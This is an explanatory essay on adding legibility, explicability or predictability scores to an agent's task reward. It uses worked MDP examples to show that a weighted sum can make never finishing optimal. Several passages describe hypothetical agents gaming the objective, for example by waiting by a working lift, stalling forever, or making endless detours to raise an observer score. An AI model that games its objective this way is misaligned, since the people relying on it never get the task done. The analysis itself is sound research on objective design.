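# Why weighting a task objective against an explicability or legibility term can leave no guarantee of task completion

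## What does it mean to add an explicability or legibility score to an agent's task?

A robot arm lifts a cup and moves it towards a person sitting at a table. Its path may not show whether it is about to hand the cup over or set it down. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, count this as a failure even when the arm carries out its task correctly. A common remedy is to make the agent maximise a weighted sum of its task reward and a score for how well an observer can read its behaviour. A gain in that score can then make up for a loss in task reward, so the best behaviour under the sum may do the task badly or never finish it.

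Designers add the second term because it benefits the people nearby. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot that shares control with a person holding a joystick and has to guess which of two neighbouring objects the person wants. The efficient path looks nearly the same for both objects, so the person cannot tell whether the robot has guessed right. In a simulation, 20 participants were asked halfway through each trial whether the robot had understood. They answered yes in 38 of 100 trials with efficient motion, and in 96 of 100 when the robot also maximised a legibility term. On a real arm, with 15 participants, joystick effort fell by 27% while the reach took 12% longer (11.1 seconds against 9.9). Doubling the weight on legibility in the simulation did not change ratings of the collaboration, and some participants found the robot too assertive.

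### The task as a Markov decision process

Much of this literature describes the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of acting step by step when actions have uncertain effects. An MDP has a set of states $S$ (for example, where a robot is and what it holds) and a set of actions $A$. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the reward function $R(s,a,s')$ gives the agent's reward for that step. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Many MDPs also have terminal states, where the agent stays forever and receives no further reward.

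A policy $\pi$ is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each situation. Its return is the total reward that it can expect to collect. Writing $r_t$ for the reward that $R$ gives at step $t$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\middle|\; \pi\,\right]$$

When $R$ is the agent's own task reward and $T$ describes how the environment really works, $J$ is the task return. An ordinary agent tries only to find the policy with the highest $J$.

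*How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors* (Lepers, Lemonnier and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small maze. The agent receives −0.04 for each move, −1 for bumping into a wall, and +1 for reaching the exit. Without discounting, a ten-move route earns about 0.6 and a forty-move route about −0.6 (calculated from these rewards, not reported in the paper). In the paper, a policy is proper if it reaches a terminal state with probability 1 from any starting point. A proper policy can take either route, even though the longer one earns much less reward.

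### What the observer believes

To score how an agent's behaviour looks to an observer, the designer needs a second model, of what the observer believes about the agent and its environment. In *Explicable Policy Search* (2022), Gong and Zhang represent the two models as MDPs with the same states and actions. The agent's MDP has the true transition function and the reward an engineer wrote. The observer's MDP has the transition function the observer believes is correct and the observer's idea of what the agent should value. Solving the observer's MDP, with some allowance for human error, gives the policy the observer expects to see.

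Their example is a drone in heavy wind. An observer who does not know about the wind expects a nearly straight flight, which the wind makes impossible. The drone can fly a smooth curve, which is more efficient because it needs fewer sharp turns, or a zigzag, which stays closer to the expected line and so probably looks more normal.

Gong and Zhang found a similar gap when they tested people. They showed participants a simulated car on a sleety road behind another car that slows abruptly, and 12 of 14 expected the brakes to work well. A new group of 11 people then rated several driving styles from 1 to 10. The car that maximised task reward alone steered into the next lane at once and averaged 5.0. The car trained with the extra term braked first, as people expected, then changed lanes, and averaged 7.6. Eleven raters is a small sample, but their preference is informative because it favoured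 behaviour that matched a false belief about the brakes.

Most of this work assumes that the observer only watches, and does not suspect the agent of acting for an audience. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) states this assumption explicitly, and uses it to avoid modeling many levels of beliefs about beliefs.

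### Explicability

Explicability is how closely behaviour matches what the observer expects of the agent. Gong and Zhang measure it over whole trajectories, meaning complete sequences of states and actions. Let $p_A(\tau)$ be the probability that the agent produces trajectory $\tau$, and $p^H_A(\tau)$ the probability that the observer's model gives to it. The score is the negative Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

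$$E_{\text{exp}}(\pi) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_A \,\|\, p^H_A\right) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_A}\left[\log\frac{p_A(\tau)}{p^H_A(\tau)}\right]$$

The score is 0 when the distributions match exactly and negative otherwise. Suppose the observer gives the left-hand path a probability of 0.9 and the right-hand path 0.1. An agent that always goes right scores $\log 0.1 \approx -2.3$, and one that always goes left scores about −0.11. Only an agent that goes left nine times in ten scores 0. If an agent does something the observer thinks impossible, its score is minus infinity.

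The comparison covers the environment as well as the agent's choices. As Gong and Zhang remark, an agent that maximises this score has a reason to avoid places where the world does not work as the observer believes, even if its own choices there would look normal.

### Legibility

Legibility is how quickly and confidently the observer can infer the agent's true goal from its behaviour. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) formalised it for robot arms, using the example of a hand reaching for one of two objects. People expect a straight reach, but early on it could be heading for either object. A reach that bends away from the wrong object looks odder but reveals the goal sooner.

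Miura and Zilberstein, in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (2021), carry the idea over to MDPs. The observer holds a belief $b$, a probability for each possible goal $\theta$. The ideal belief $b^*$ puts probability 1 on the true goal, and the agent's reward at each step is the negative distance between the two:

$$e_{\text{leg}} = -\lVert b - b^* \rVert_2$$

Computing $b$ takes a model of how the observer reasons. Miura and Zilberstein use one from cognitive science, in which the observer assumes that an agent with goal $\theta$ mostly takes good actions for $\theta$ and sometimes errs. Let $Q^*(s,a\mid\theta)$ be the return from taking action $a$ now and acting perfectly for $\theta$ afterwards. The assumed policy is a "softmax", which makes better actions exponentially more likely, and Bayes' rule turns each observed action into a new belief:

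$$\hat\pi(a\mid s,\theta)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a\mid\theta)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*(s,a'\mid\theta)}},\qquad b_{t+1}(\theta)\;\propto\;\hat\pi(a_t\mid s_t,\theta)\,b_t(\theta)$$

The number $\beta$ sets how rational the observer takes the agent to be; at $\beta=0$ every action is equally likely. (The update leaves out the transition probabilities because they cancel when they are the same for every goal.)

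In one of their mazes an agent can head for goal A or goal B. With $\beta=1$, the observer's model gives the action "south" a probability of about 0.08 if the goal is A and 0.05 if it is B. The rest of the calculation is not in their paper, but it follows directly. Suppose that the observer starts at 50–50 and sees the agent choose south. The belief in A becomes

$$\frac{0.08\times 0.5}{0.08\times 0.5+0.05\times 0.5}=\frac{0.08}{0.13}\approx 0.62$$

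and the legibility reward rises from −0.71 to −0.54. A second action with the same pair of likelihoods would take the belief to 0.72 and the reward to −0.40.

South is not a good move for either goal. The maze allows nine actions, so an agent choosing at random would go south 11% of the time, more often than an agent bound for A or for B. Going south helps only by informing the observer, because it is a bit less bad for A than for B. Miura and Zilberstein's legible agent does make this detour. They also point out that moving away from both goals makes the agent look random. If we add a "random agent" to the hypotheses and give all three equal probability at the start, one step south raises the belief in randomness from 0.33 to 0.46, while the belief in A stays the same (again a calculation from their figures). Their measure of explicability penalises the belief that the agent is random, and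 the detour shrank when they combined this measure with legibility.

### Predictability

Predictability is how easily the observer can guess what the agent will do next. Lepers and colleagues suppose that at every step the observer bets on the most likely next action under her model, choosing at random if several tie. Writing $\text{pred}(a\mid s)$ for the probability that her bet lands on the action $a$ that the agent really takes, the reward is

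$$e_{\text{pred}} = \text{pred}(a\mid s) - 1$$

A correct, untied guess scores 0, a two-way tie that includes the right action scores −0.5, and a wrong guess scores −1. Without discounting, the expected total is minus the expected number of wrong guesses. In a second version, the observer guesses the next state instead of the action, and the two versions can favour different policies.

The terms vary between papers. Dragan and Srinivasa call motion "predictable" when it matches what people expect given a known goal, and Pagliarani and colleagues use the word the same way. In research on task planning, that property is closer to explicability.

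### The weighted sum

All three scores break up into amounts per step, just as task reward does. (For explicability this works because the logarithm turns a product of step probabilities into a sum.) So an observer score $E(\pi)$ is in effect another return, in a different currency: log-probabilities, distances between beliefs, or wrong guesses. The usual way to combine it with the task is to pick a weight $\lambda$ and maximise

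$$J(\pi) + \lambda E(\pi)$$

The formula goes back to work on planning. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, a preprint of a paper published in 2017, had a robot look for the plan that minimises

$$\text{cost}(\pi) + \alpha\cdot\text{dist}(\pi,\pi^H)$$

where $\pi^H$ is the plan that the human anticipates. Apart from the signs it is the same sum, with $\alpha$ in the role of $\lambda$. Since nobody can read $\pi^H$ out of a person's head, Zhang and colleagues asked people to label each action of a plan with the subtask it seemed to serve, and trained a model to predict the labels. One of their explicability scores was simply the share of actions that received any label at all. Kulkarni, Zha and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, kept the sum without an explicit weight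 and learned the distance from people's ratings of plans.

In *Explicable Policy Search*, Gong and Zhang then extended the formula from plans to policies in stochastic environments. They call $\lambda$ the reconciliation factor and tuned it by hand to values between 2.0 and 2.8. They chose a linear sum for consistency with the earlier papers and to keep the mathematics simple. Current work by Liu and colleagues uses a similar sum. Their robot picks each movement to maximise the sum of $\lambda$ times the movement's legibility and a term for closeness to the target. Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025) also restate the sum in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, but they note that it doesn't guarantee good performance or even task completion, and they move the task return into a constraint instead.

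### The goal as a requirement and the goal as a reward

Task performance is how high the task return is, while task completion is whether the agent reaches the state that counts as done. The forty-move route through the maze completes the task but performs poorly. Liu and colleagues' arm lost some performance by moving legibly, arriving about a second late. It chose only among directions in a cone around the straight line to the target, which limited how far the legibility term could divert it. Some tasks have no state that counts as done. In another test problem from Lepers and colleagues, an agent carries water to fires that never go out, and the best it can do is keep going back and forth forever.

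Average returns can obscure how often an agent completes its task. Gong and Zhang's main results for their navigation tasks give mean return and mean explicability for each method, but not the share of runs that reached the goal. One comparison method had a mean return of 26.5 on a task where the reward for reaching the goal is 100. That mean could come from a few clean successes among many failures, or from some other mix of outcomes.

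The two earliest papers use classical planning, where a problem consists of an initial state, a goal, and a set of actions, each with preconditions, effects and a cost. A sequence of actions counts as a plan only if it ends in the goal, so every plan completes the task. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to darken a room by closing the blinds, switching off the lights or smashing the bulbs. Smashing the bulbs may well have the lowest cost for a robot that cannot easily move, and the distance term is meant to steer it towards a more acceptable plan. All three plans darken the room, so however large $\alpha$ is, the worst outcome is a high-cost plan that still reaches the goal.

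Kulkarni and colleagues define an explicable plan as one that achieves the goal and, among the plans that do, minimises cost plus distance from the plan the human expects. They explain that the robot cannot simply carry out the expected plan, because that plan may be impossible for it or have too high a cost. The expected plan can therefore serve only as a guide in a search through plans that do work.

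*Explicable Policy Search* maximizes a sum that looks almost identical, but over all policies, including those that never reach the goal. In its navigation tasks, the reward is +100 for the goal area and −100 for a pit. The goal counts only through this reward, so a policy that ignores it misses out on 100 points but remains a candidate.

More generally, discounting limits the loss from never finishing. In the maze with $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that wanders forever without touching a wall or the exit gets a return of $-0.04/(1-0.99) = -4$ (the paper itself solves the maze without discounting). Because this loss is finite, another term in the sum can outweigh it.

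Without discounting, the same wandering has a value of minus infinity, so reaching the goal becomes a requirement again. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, give two conditions for this: at least one policy must reach a terminal state with probability 1, and a policy's value must be minus infinity from any state where it might fail to reach one. Problems that meet both conditions are called stochastic shortest path problems. The conditions apply to the reward the agent actually maximises, including any observer score, so a task that meets them may stop meeting them once the designer changes that reward. In their goal-directed experiments, Lepers, Thomas and Buffet kept the discount factor $\gamma$ at 0.99, partly to show the pathological behaviour that can result.

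## How can a higher observer score pay for an unfinished task?

If the penalty for never finishing is finite, a large enough gain elsewhere in the sum can outweigh it. Hanni and colleagues write that for any λ above 0 there is "no guarantee of task performance or even achievement", because the agent may be able to raise its explicability score to compensate for doing the task worse. They say this while rejecting an obvious fix, which is to keep the weighted sum and add limits on safety costs. Such limits exclude dangerous policies but still allow idle ones, since a robot that never leaves its charging dock will usually satisfy all of them.

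Hanni and colleagues give no derivation or worked case for this claim, so the ones that follow are not theirs.

### The exchange rate

Take a policy $c$ that completes the task and a policy $f$ that fails to. An agent that maximises the weighted sum prefers $f$ when $J_f + \lambda E_f > J_c + \lambda E_c$, which rearranges to

$$\lambda\,(E_f - E_c) > J_c - J_f$$

The right-hand side is the task return that the agent loses by failing. The left-hand side is the observer score that it gains, converted into task reward at a rate of λ points per unit. If $f$ has the higher observer score, failing wins once

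$$\lambda > \frac{J_c - J_f}{E_f - E_c}$$

If $f$ has no advantage in observer score and the task reward correctly favours completion, no positive weight can give $f$ the higher combined score.

The agent's best policy fails the task only if some failing policy $f$ scores higher than every completing policy, including the compromises. A policy that completes the task and also looks fairly normal can therefore prevent failure, much as Gong and Zhang's simulated car found a compromise by braking first and then changing lanes.

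The inequality contains no term for completion. A loss of eight points of task return counts the same whether the delivery is slower or never happens. People who build country rankings by adding up indicators have the same problem. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) points out that people usually choose a weight to express how important an indicator is, but in a sum the weight sets a trade-off. A surplus on one indicator can offset a deficit on another, at a constant rate if the sum is linear. Likewise, an engineer who sets λ to 2 may only mean that looking normal matters quite a lot. In the sum, each extra unit of observer score then makes up for the loss of 2 points of task reward, and no minimum task reward is required.

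### A robot at the lift

Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel to the third floor of a building with one lift and no other way up. The lift works. The person watching wrongly believes that it is broken, and expects the robot to wait beside it. The numbers here are invented for illustration:

| Policy | Task return $J$ | Observer score $E$ | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
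| Ride the lift and deliver | 6 | −5 | 1 | −4 |
| Wait by the lift | −2 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −3 |

At a weight of 1, riding scores 3.5 points more than waiting. At a weight of 2, waiting scores 1 point more, so the parcel stays on the ground floor. The two scores are equal at a weight of $8/4.5 \approx 1.78$.

The planner chose correctly between these two policies, since waiting has the higher weighted sum when λ = 2. The task reward isn't the problem either, because delivery earns 8 points more than waiting whatever the weight. The designer may have wanted only a slightly more explicable robot.

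The threshold of 1.78 also depends on the units of the observer score. Using base-2 logarithms instead of natural ones would multiply every score by 1.44 and lower the threshold to about 1.23, even though the robot, the lift and the observer stayed the same. Hanni and colleagues dislike the weight partly because the two terms are on different scales, which makes it hard to relate λ to how much anyone cares about either term.

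The table compares two fixed behaviours. With Gong and Zhang's divergence score the robot can do better by randomising, because that score is highest when the robot's probabilities match the observer's. Suppose that −5 and −0.5 are the logarithms of the probabilities that the observer gives to riding and waiting. The best mixture of the two then rides with probability

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(8 - 4.5\lambda)/\lambda}}$$

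The probability of delivery is about 0.97 at λ = 1 and 0.38 at λ = 2. The robot therefore delivers less and less often as the weight rises, rather than switching suddenly at λ = 1.78, and even at λ = 1 it leaves about 3% of parcels behind.

### Why the observer's mistake matters

Waiting has a good observer score only because the observer is wrong about the lift. If someone corrects her and the two scores swap, riding has −0.5 and waiting has −5. Waiting is then worse on both the task objective and the observer score, so its weighted total is lower at every positive weight.

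Gong and Zhang point out that the agent has an incentive to avoid places where the observer's expectations are wrong. This incentive does little harm when another route exists. In two of their simulated mazes, the observer overestimates the risk of falling into a pit. The weighted agent detours around the pit and still reaches the goal, with average returns of 95.5 and 94.1, compared with 97.5 and 95.7 for an agent that ignores the observer.

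The robot can reach the third floor only by lift. Every delivery therefore includes a ride that the observer thinks is impossible or nearly impossible, so a robot that avoids contradicting the observer's expectations cannot make the delivery.

Behaving normally before and after the ride cannot offset the penalty for the ride either. The divergence between two distributions over trajectories is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. None of these can be negative, so behaving exactly as expected for the rest of the trip adds 0 to the score.

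The penalty also grows with the observer's confidence that the lift is broken. A score of −5 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 150. If she gives riding a chance of one in a million, its score drops to −13.8, and the robot waits once the weight reaches about 0.6. If she is certain that the lift is broken, riding scores minus infinity and the robot waits at any positive weight. Practical systems soften this. Gong and Zhang, for example, learn a stand-in for the observer's probabilities from people's comparisons of trajectories and clip its values to a fixed range, which limits the penalty for a surprising action.

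A real person who saw the lift doors open would probably change her mind. Gong and Zhang assume that the observer's false belief does not easily update as she watches. They consider this reasonable for ingrained biases, but less so where the human lacks information that the agent has. The lift is arguably the second kind of case. A model that let her learn from the first ride would reduce the penalty for later rides, but the first would still carry the full penalty.

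Besides false beliefs, randomness in the environment can draw the agent away from its task. Gong and Zhang's full score includes a bonus for such randomness. They explain that where outcomes are noisier, the agent's choices matter less, and its trajectory is more likely to match what the human expects even if its policy does not. This bonus gives the agent some reason to prefer noisy places, whether or not they are on the way to the goal.

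### When the weighted agent still finishes

Hanni and colleagues claim only that the weighted sum does not guarantee completion. Whether a particular agent fails depends on the numbers, and Gong and Zhang describe a case similar to the lift example, but with the opposite outcome.

Their third maze has two routes to the goal, one over ice and one over sand. The observer believes that the agent slips on ice and copes well with sand. In fact the agent is good on ice and easily gets stuck in sand, so the only workable route is the one the observer expects it to struggle on. With a weight somewhere between 2.0 and 2.8, the agent still took the ice. Its average return over 100 runs was 96.8, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Reaching the goal is worth 100 points, so a single failure would have made the standard deviation much larger. Almost certainly, then, every run succeeded.

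Even at λ = 2.8, the observer score would have to rise by about 36 units to offset losing the 100 points at the goal (calculated from Gong and Zhang's figures). They give the same explanation, that following the human's expectation would have meant a huge loss of task reward.

In the fourth maze, Gong and Zhang changed only the sand, making it slow but passable. The agent took the sand, as the observer expected, and averaged 92.4, compared with 93.3 for an agent that maximised task reward alone. It followed the observer's false belief when doing so lost it about a point, but not when doing so would have kept it from reaching the goal. This sensible behaviour depended on the goal reward being large relative to the weight, λ. When Gong and Zhang raised λ from 0 to 3, the routes in all four mazes moved from the task-optimal one towards the one the observer expected. In the third maze, the agent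 gets stuck on the expected route.

Task completion is much less at risk when the observer and the agent agree. Gong and Zhang also ran the four mazes with simulated observers who had no false beliefs. With these observers, the weighted agent behaved like the agent that maximised task reward alone, and it learned somewhat faster because the observer's expectations guided it correctly.

Agreement does not have to be perfect to guarantee completion. Let $h$ be the policy with the highest possible observer score, and suppose that it completes the task and has a higher task return than any failing policy. A failing policy then has a lower task return than $h$ and an observer score that is at best equal, so its combined score is lower at every weight. This follows from the inequality above and is not a result from the papers. The expected behaviour can be slow or clumsy, as long as it completes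 the task.

In a 2025 experiment, Lepers and colleagues dropped the task reward altogether. Their agent moved through a maze with three possible goals, where the observer could see only one row of cells. The agent's only reward was a penalty at each step equal to the observer's belief that it was moving at random. It went straight to a visible cell that was consistent with all three goals, and from there to its actual goal as fast as possible. Its ordinary task reward would have been −0.13, the same as for an agent that took a shortest path. Lepers and colleagues explain that behaving normally in this maze means reaching the goal quickly, so given what this observer expected, the observer score also rewarded completing the task. For legibility and for the predictability of actions, they had to add a task cost to obtain policies that reach the goal.

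### Legibility needs no mistake

With legibility, the score and the task can conflict even if the observer is right about everything except the agent's goal. She may know exactly how the lift works and how the robot would behave for each possible destination, but the behaviour that best reveals the destination can still be a poor way of getting there.

Miura and Zilberstein (2020), in *Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments*, write that a maximally legible policy "could be arbitrarily worse" in task reward than an optimal one. In their example, a blue car is waiting at an intersection to turn left across the path of an oncoming red car, and its driver is unsure whether the red car will yield. The red car is not going to yield, and can make this clear by accelerating before it reaches the intersection. If another car in front of the red one then slows down, a red car that maximises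 only legibility may not stop and could hit it.

The paper gives no proof of this remark, but its observer model suggests why the loss has no limit. The observer tells intentions apart by how much better an action is for one than for another. A crash is bad under both. If the designer raises the penalty for crashing from 100 points to 10,000 under both intentions, the comparison hardly changes, and speeding up remains about as informative. The legible policy can then stay the same while its task return falls by thousands of points.

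An agent can earn some observer scores without making progress on its task. Miura and Zilberstein (2021) consider an agent that is rewarded for keeping its goal obscure, and note that it can earn this reward by doing nothing. Another agent has to spell a word with blocks, and its observer doubts that it can handle an oddly shaped one. If it is rewarded for demonstrating that ability, it can keep picking up that block instead of spelling the word. For the secretive agent, Miura and Zilberstein say the reward has to include the underlying task reward to ensure progress. Including it gives the agent a reason to act, but the strength of that reason depends on the weight given to the task reward.

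The remark about arbitrarily bad policies concerns an agent that maximises only legibility, which is the limit of the weighted sum as λ grows. At any finite λ, the inequality means the agent never gives up more task return than λ times the observer score it gains. So a weighted version of the red car will brake if the expected penalty for a crash exceeds that amount. But to set the penalty high enough, the designer has to know how much observer score the car could gain by not braking.

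## When is it optimal for the agent never to finish?

In the lift example, waiting had a fixed task return of −2. A real robot waits one step at a time, so whether its total loss stays finite depends on the penalty for each step and the discount applied to later steps.

### Stochastic shortest path problems

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, consider an agent that wants to reach a destination at the lowest expected total cost. Each move has a cost, and late costs count as much as early ones. Chance can affect where a move leads. Eaton and Zadeh studied an early problem of this kind, intercepting a randomly moving target in the shortest expected time.

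As before, at least one policy must be proper, and every improper policy must have a value of minus infinity from at least one starting state. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis prove that some proper policy is then optimal, given a technical condition that always holds when the agent has finitely many actions. On a road map, where the outcome of each move is certain, the condition on improper policies means that every loop has a positive length.

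*Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions* (Bertsekas and Yu, 2013) gives a simple example of when it is optimal never to finish. An agent can stay where it is at a cost of $a$ per step, or leave for the destination at a one-time cost of $b$. If $a$ is positive, leaving is optimal however large $b$ is, because staying forever has infinite cost. If $a$ is 0 and $b$ is positive, staying forever is optimal because it costs nothing. If $a$ is negative, staying forever is also optimal, because every step lowers the total cost.

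An observer score may give staying a penalty of zero, because the observer always interprets it correctly, and penalize leaving, because leaving surprises her.

### Guessing actions and guessing states

In 2024, Lepers and colleagues asked whether an agent that optimises only for predictability still reaches its goal. Their agent has no task reward of its own and minimises the expected number of wrong guesses by the observer, without discounting. The observer models the task as a valid stochastic shortest path problem, so the agent she imagines reaches the goal.

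The problem remains valid if the observer guesses actions (Proposition 1 of their paper). To see why, suppose the agent's policy keeps it forever inside some group of states away from the goal. The policy the observer expects would leave that group, so in at least one of those states it takes an action that leads out. The agent does something else there, so each time it visits that state, her guess is wrong or, at best, she is choosing between equally likely actions. The agent therefore loses at least half a point per visit, and it visits infinitely often.

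The resulting agent loses little efficiency on the task. Lepers and colleagues had people guess a robot's next move at every step through seven mazes, and analysed the answers from 19 of them. A robot that chose randomly among the shortest routes needed 189 moves in total, and people guessed wrong 30.5 times on average. The predictable robot needed 192 moves and caused 9.7 wrong guesses. Part of this improvement required no extra moves, since a robot that took shortest routes but always broke ties in the same way caused 16.4 wrong guesses.

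Proposition 2 of the same paper shows that the guarantee can fail if the observer guesses the next state instead. The counterexample has one starting state, one goal and two actions, here called "stay" and "try". Staying leaves the agent where it is. Trying reaches the goal with probability 0.1 and otherwise has the same effect as staying. The observer expects the agent to try, but because trying usually fails, her best guess for the next state is always the starting state.

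An agent that stays forever therefore makes every guess correct and scores 0. An agent that keeps trying makes her guess wrong exactly once, at the moment it succeeds:

$$V_{\text{try}} = 0.9\,(0+V_{\text{try}}) + 0.1\,(-1)\quad\Rightarrow\quad V_{\text{try}}=-1$$

Staying is the better policy by one point, and the only surprise that the agent avoids is the completion of its task.

The paper gives the observer's reward for the agent as +1 per step, which must be a typo for a penalty such as −1. With +1, an agent that stayed forever would collect an infinite reward, so the observer would expect it to stay. With −1, staying forever incurs an infinite penalty and trying incurs an average penalty of 10, so she expects it to try, as the argument requires.

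Whether a planning program finds the staying policy can depend on where its calculation starts. Bertsekas and Yu warn about this for their own example with $a=0$, and it also happens here (the figures are a new calculation). Value iteration, a standard method, repeatedly improves an initial estimate of a state's value. If it starts from 0, it stops at once and returns the staying policy. If it starts from −10, the estimate rises to −1 and stops there, and the two actions appear tied. A designer could run the second version, see the agent finish, and never learn that staying scores higher under the objective.

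The counterexample works only if actions have uncertain outcomes. Lepers and colleagues point out that if every outcome is certain, an agent that goes round in circles must eventually reach a state the observer did not predict, so avoiding the goal forever once again has a value of minus infinity. Chance also has milder effects in the state-guessing version. In one maze, two corridors take equally long on average, but one has slippery cells where the agent may slide two cells instead of one. The agent took the dry corridor, even though its first step that way went against the observer's prediction.

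### A cost for every step

In the counterexample, any time penalty, however small, makes finishing optimal. The following calculation is not in the paper. Suppose the agent receives a penalty of $c > 0$ at every step, whichever action it takes. Without discounting, staying forever then has a value of $-\infty$, while trying takes ten steps on average and has a value of $-1-10c$.

With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the two values are

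$$V_{\text{stay}}=-\frac{c}{1-\gamma},\qquad V_{\text{try}}=-c-0.1+0.9\,\gamma V_{\text{try}}=-\frac{c+0.1}{1-0.9\,\gamma}$$

Finishing wins if it has the smaller loss:

$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{c+0.1}{1-0.9\,\gamma}&<\frac{c}{1-\gamma}\\
(c+0.1)(1-\gamma)&<c\,(1-0.9\,\gamma)\\
0.1\,(1-\gamma)&<0.1\,\gamma c\\
c&>\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}
\end{aligned}$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ the step cost has to exceed about 0.0101. At $\gamma=0.9$ it has to exceed 0.111.

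The success probability of 0.1 cancels, so the threshold is the same for easy and hard tasks. Finishing adds one wrong guess but spares the agent all later step costs, which total $\gamma c/(1-\gamma)$ when discounted to the moment of finishing. If finishing lowers the observer score by $D$ points instead of 1, and the designer weights that score by $\lambda$, the threshold becomes $\lambda D(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. For $\lambda=2$, $D=5$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the threshold is about 0.1 per step.

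At $\gamma=0.99$, a cost of 0.01 per step is slightly too low to make trying optimal, because staying forever has a value of −1.000 and trying has a value of −1.009.

### Why discounting makes stalling affordable

Lepers and colleagues mention that a discounted problem is equivalent to an undiscounted one that ends by itself with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. At $\gamma=0.99$, the problem ends after about 100 steps on average. The agent can stall until then, for an expected total penalty of $100c$, and never incur the penalty for finishing. The totals for stalling and finishing are both finite, so the exchange-rate inequality from the lift example applies again.

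Engineers often choose the discount factor for convenience. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) argue that it has little meaning in an engineering context, and derive conditions under which it causes an agent to miss its goal. They recommend optimising the true cost, such as time or energy, and letting the agent stop when it reaches the goal.

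A discount factor close enough to 1 does less harm. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies tasks where the only reward is a pass or fail at the end. If the agent chooses from finitely many policies, there is a critical value of $\gamma$, the Blackwell discount factor, above which an optimal policy also takes the shortest path to success. In the stay-or-try example, rearranging the threshold gives a critical value of $1/(1+c)$. For a step cost of 0.01 that is 0.9901, so 0.99 is too low and 0.991 is high enough. This is difficult to apply in practice because the critical value depends on the problem, and nobody can work it out in advance for a large one.

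Discounting can also leave an agent with no optimal policy when it is required to finish the task. In an example from *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021), an agent must reach a target with probability 1 and, subject to that, minimise its discounted cost. Whatever policy it follows, it could do slightly better by staying at the start a little longer. Adding a cost of 0.1 for each step of delay does not help if the discount factor is below 0.1. Such a steep discount is unusual, but the example shows that a positive cost of waiting does not by itself remove the incentive to delay.

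Many discounted agents will still finish, because stalling can lead to more wrong guesses than finishing does. Suppose the observer sees everything and guesses the agent's actions, and the agent steps back and forth in a corridor where she expects it to walk on. Half of her guesses are wrong, which at $\gamma=0.99$ adds up to about 50 discounted errors. In the hardest of the seven mazes, even a random shortest route had a predicted 10.5 wrong guesses, far fewer than stepping back and forth.

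### Negative rewards with a finite total

In a 2025 paper on observers who see only part of the scene, Lepers and colleagues prove that the undiscounted problem is a valid stochastic shortest path problem if the agent's reward in every non-terminal state is at most some fixed negative number. An agent that might never finish then has some probability of losing at least a fixed amount at every step forever, so its value is minus infinity. Negative rewards without such a bound are not enough, because they can shrink towards 0 and have a finite sum, as in $-\tfrac12-\tfrac14-\tfrac18-\dots=-1$.

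Legibility penalties can shrink in this way because they depend on how much doubt the observer has left. Suppose the observer can see only one cell, and the goal lies $n$ hidden moves beyond it. The agent loses $e$ points per move because of her doubt. It can halve her doubt by returning to the visible cell, which takes two moves.

Setting off at once costs $ne$. Making one return trip first costs $2e+ne/2$, which is less whenever $n$ is greater than 4. After that trip the agent faces the same choice at half the scale, so another trip pays off too, and so does the next. The endless series of trips costs only

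$$2e+e+\tfrac12 e+\dots=4e$$

If the goal is ten moves away, setting off at once gives a total penalty of $10e$. Each further trip before setting off brings the total closer to $4e$, but only an agent that never sets off reaches $4e$. The optimal policy is therefore to keep showing the observer where the agent is about to go and never set off, even though the reward is negative at every step.

Adding a step cost $c$ makes the agent finish, but not promptly. With $n=10$, one more return trip saves $3e$ points of doubt and adds $2c$ in step costs. If $c=0.01$ and $e$ starts at 0.4, the agent makes six return trips before it leaves for the goal.

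Lepers and colleagues recommend a general form of the same repair, adding a small positive multiple of a valid task cost to the observer score. Researchers on shortest paths have long used a similar device. Francis-Staite (2022), in *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments*, describes regions where an agent can remain forever at no cost. She notes that real actions usually cost at least a little time, and adds a small amount to every zero cost. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (2020) notes that such an addition keeps every proper policy proper and gives every improper one an infinite cost from some state. The added cost must be able to change which policy is best, so potential-based shaping, which adds reward without changing the best policy, would not work.

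Multiplying an objective by a positive constant does not change its best policy, so adding 0.001 times the task cost to the observer score is equivalent to using the usual weighted sum with λ = 1,000. Without discounting, even a weight this large is compatible with finishing, as long as the observer score is never positive. With discounting, the weight can determine whether finishing is optimal. In the stay-or-try example with a task cost of 1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$, finishing is optimal only if λ is below 99.

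### What happened in the mazes

Lepers and colleagues tested these scores in mazes where the observer sees the agent only in certain cells. They set $\gamma$ to 0.99. Each move lowered the task reward by 0.01, and each collision with a wall lowered it by 1.

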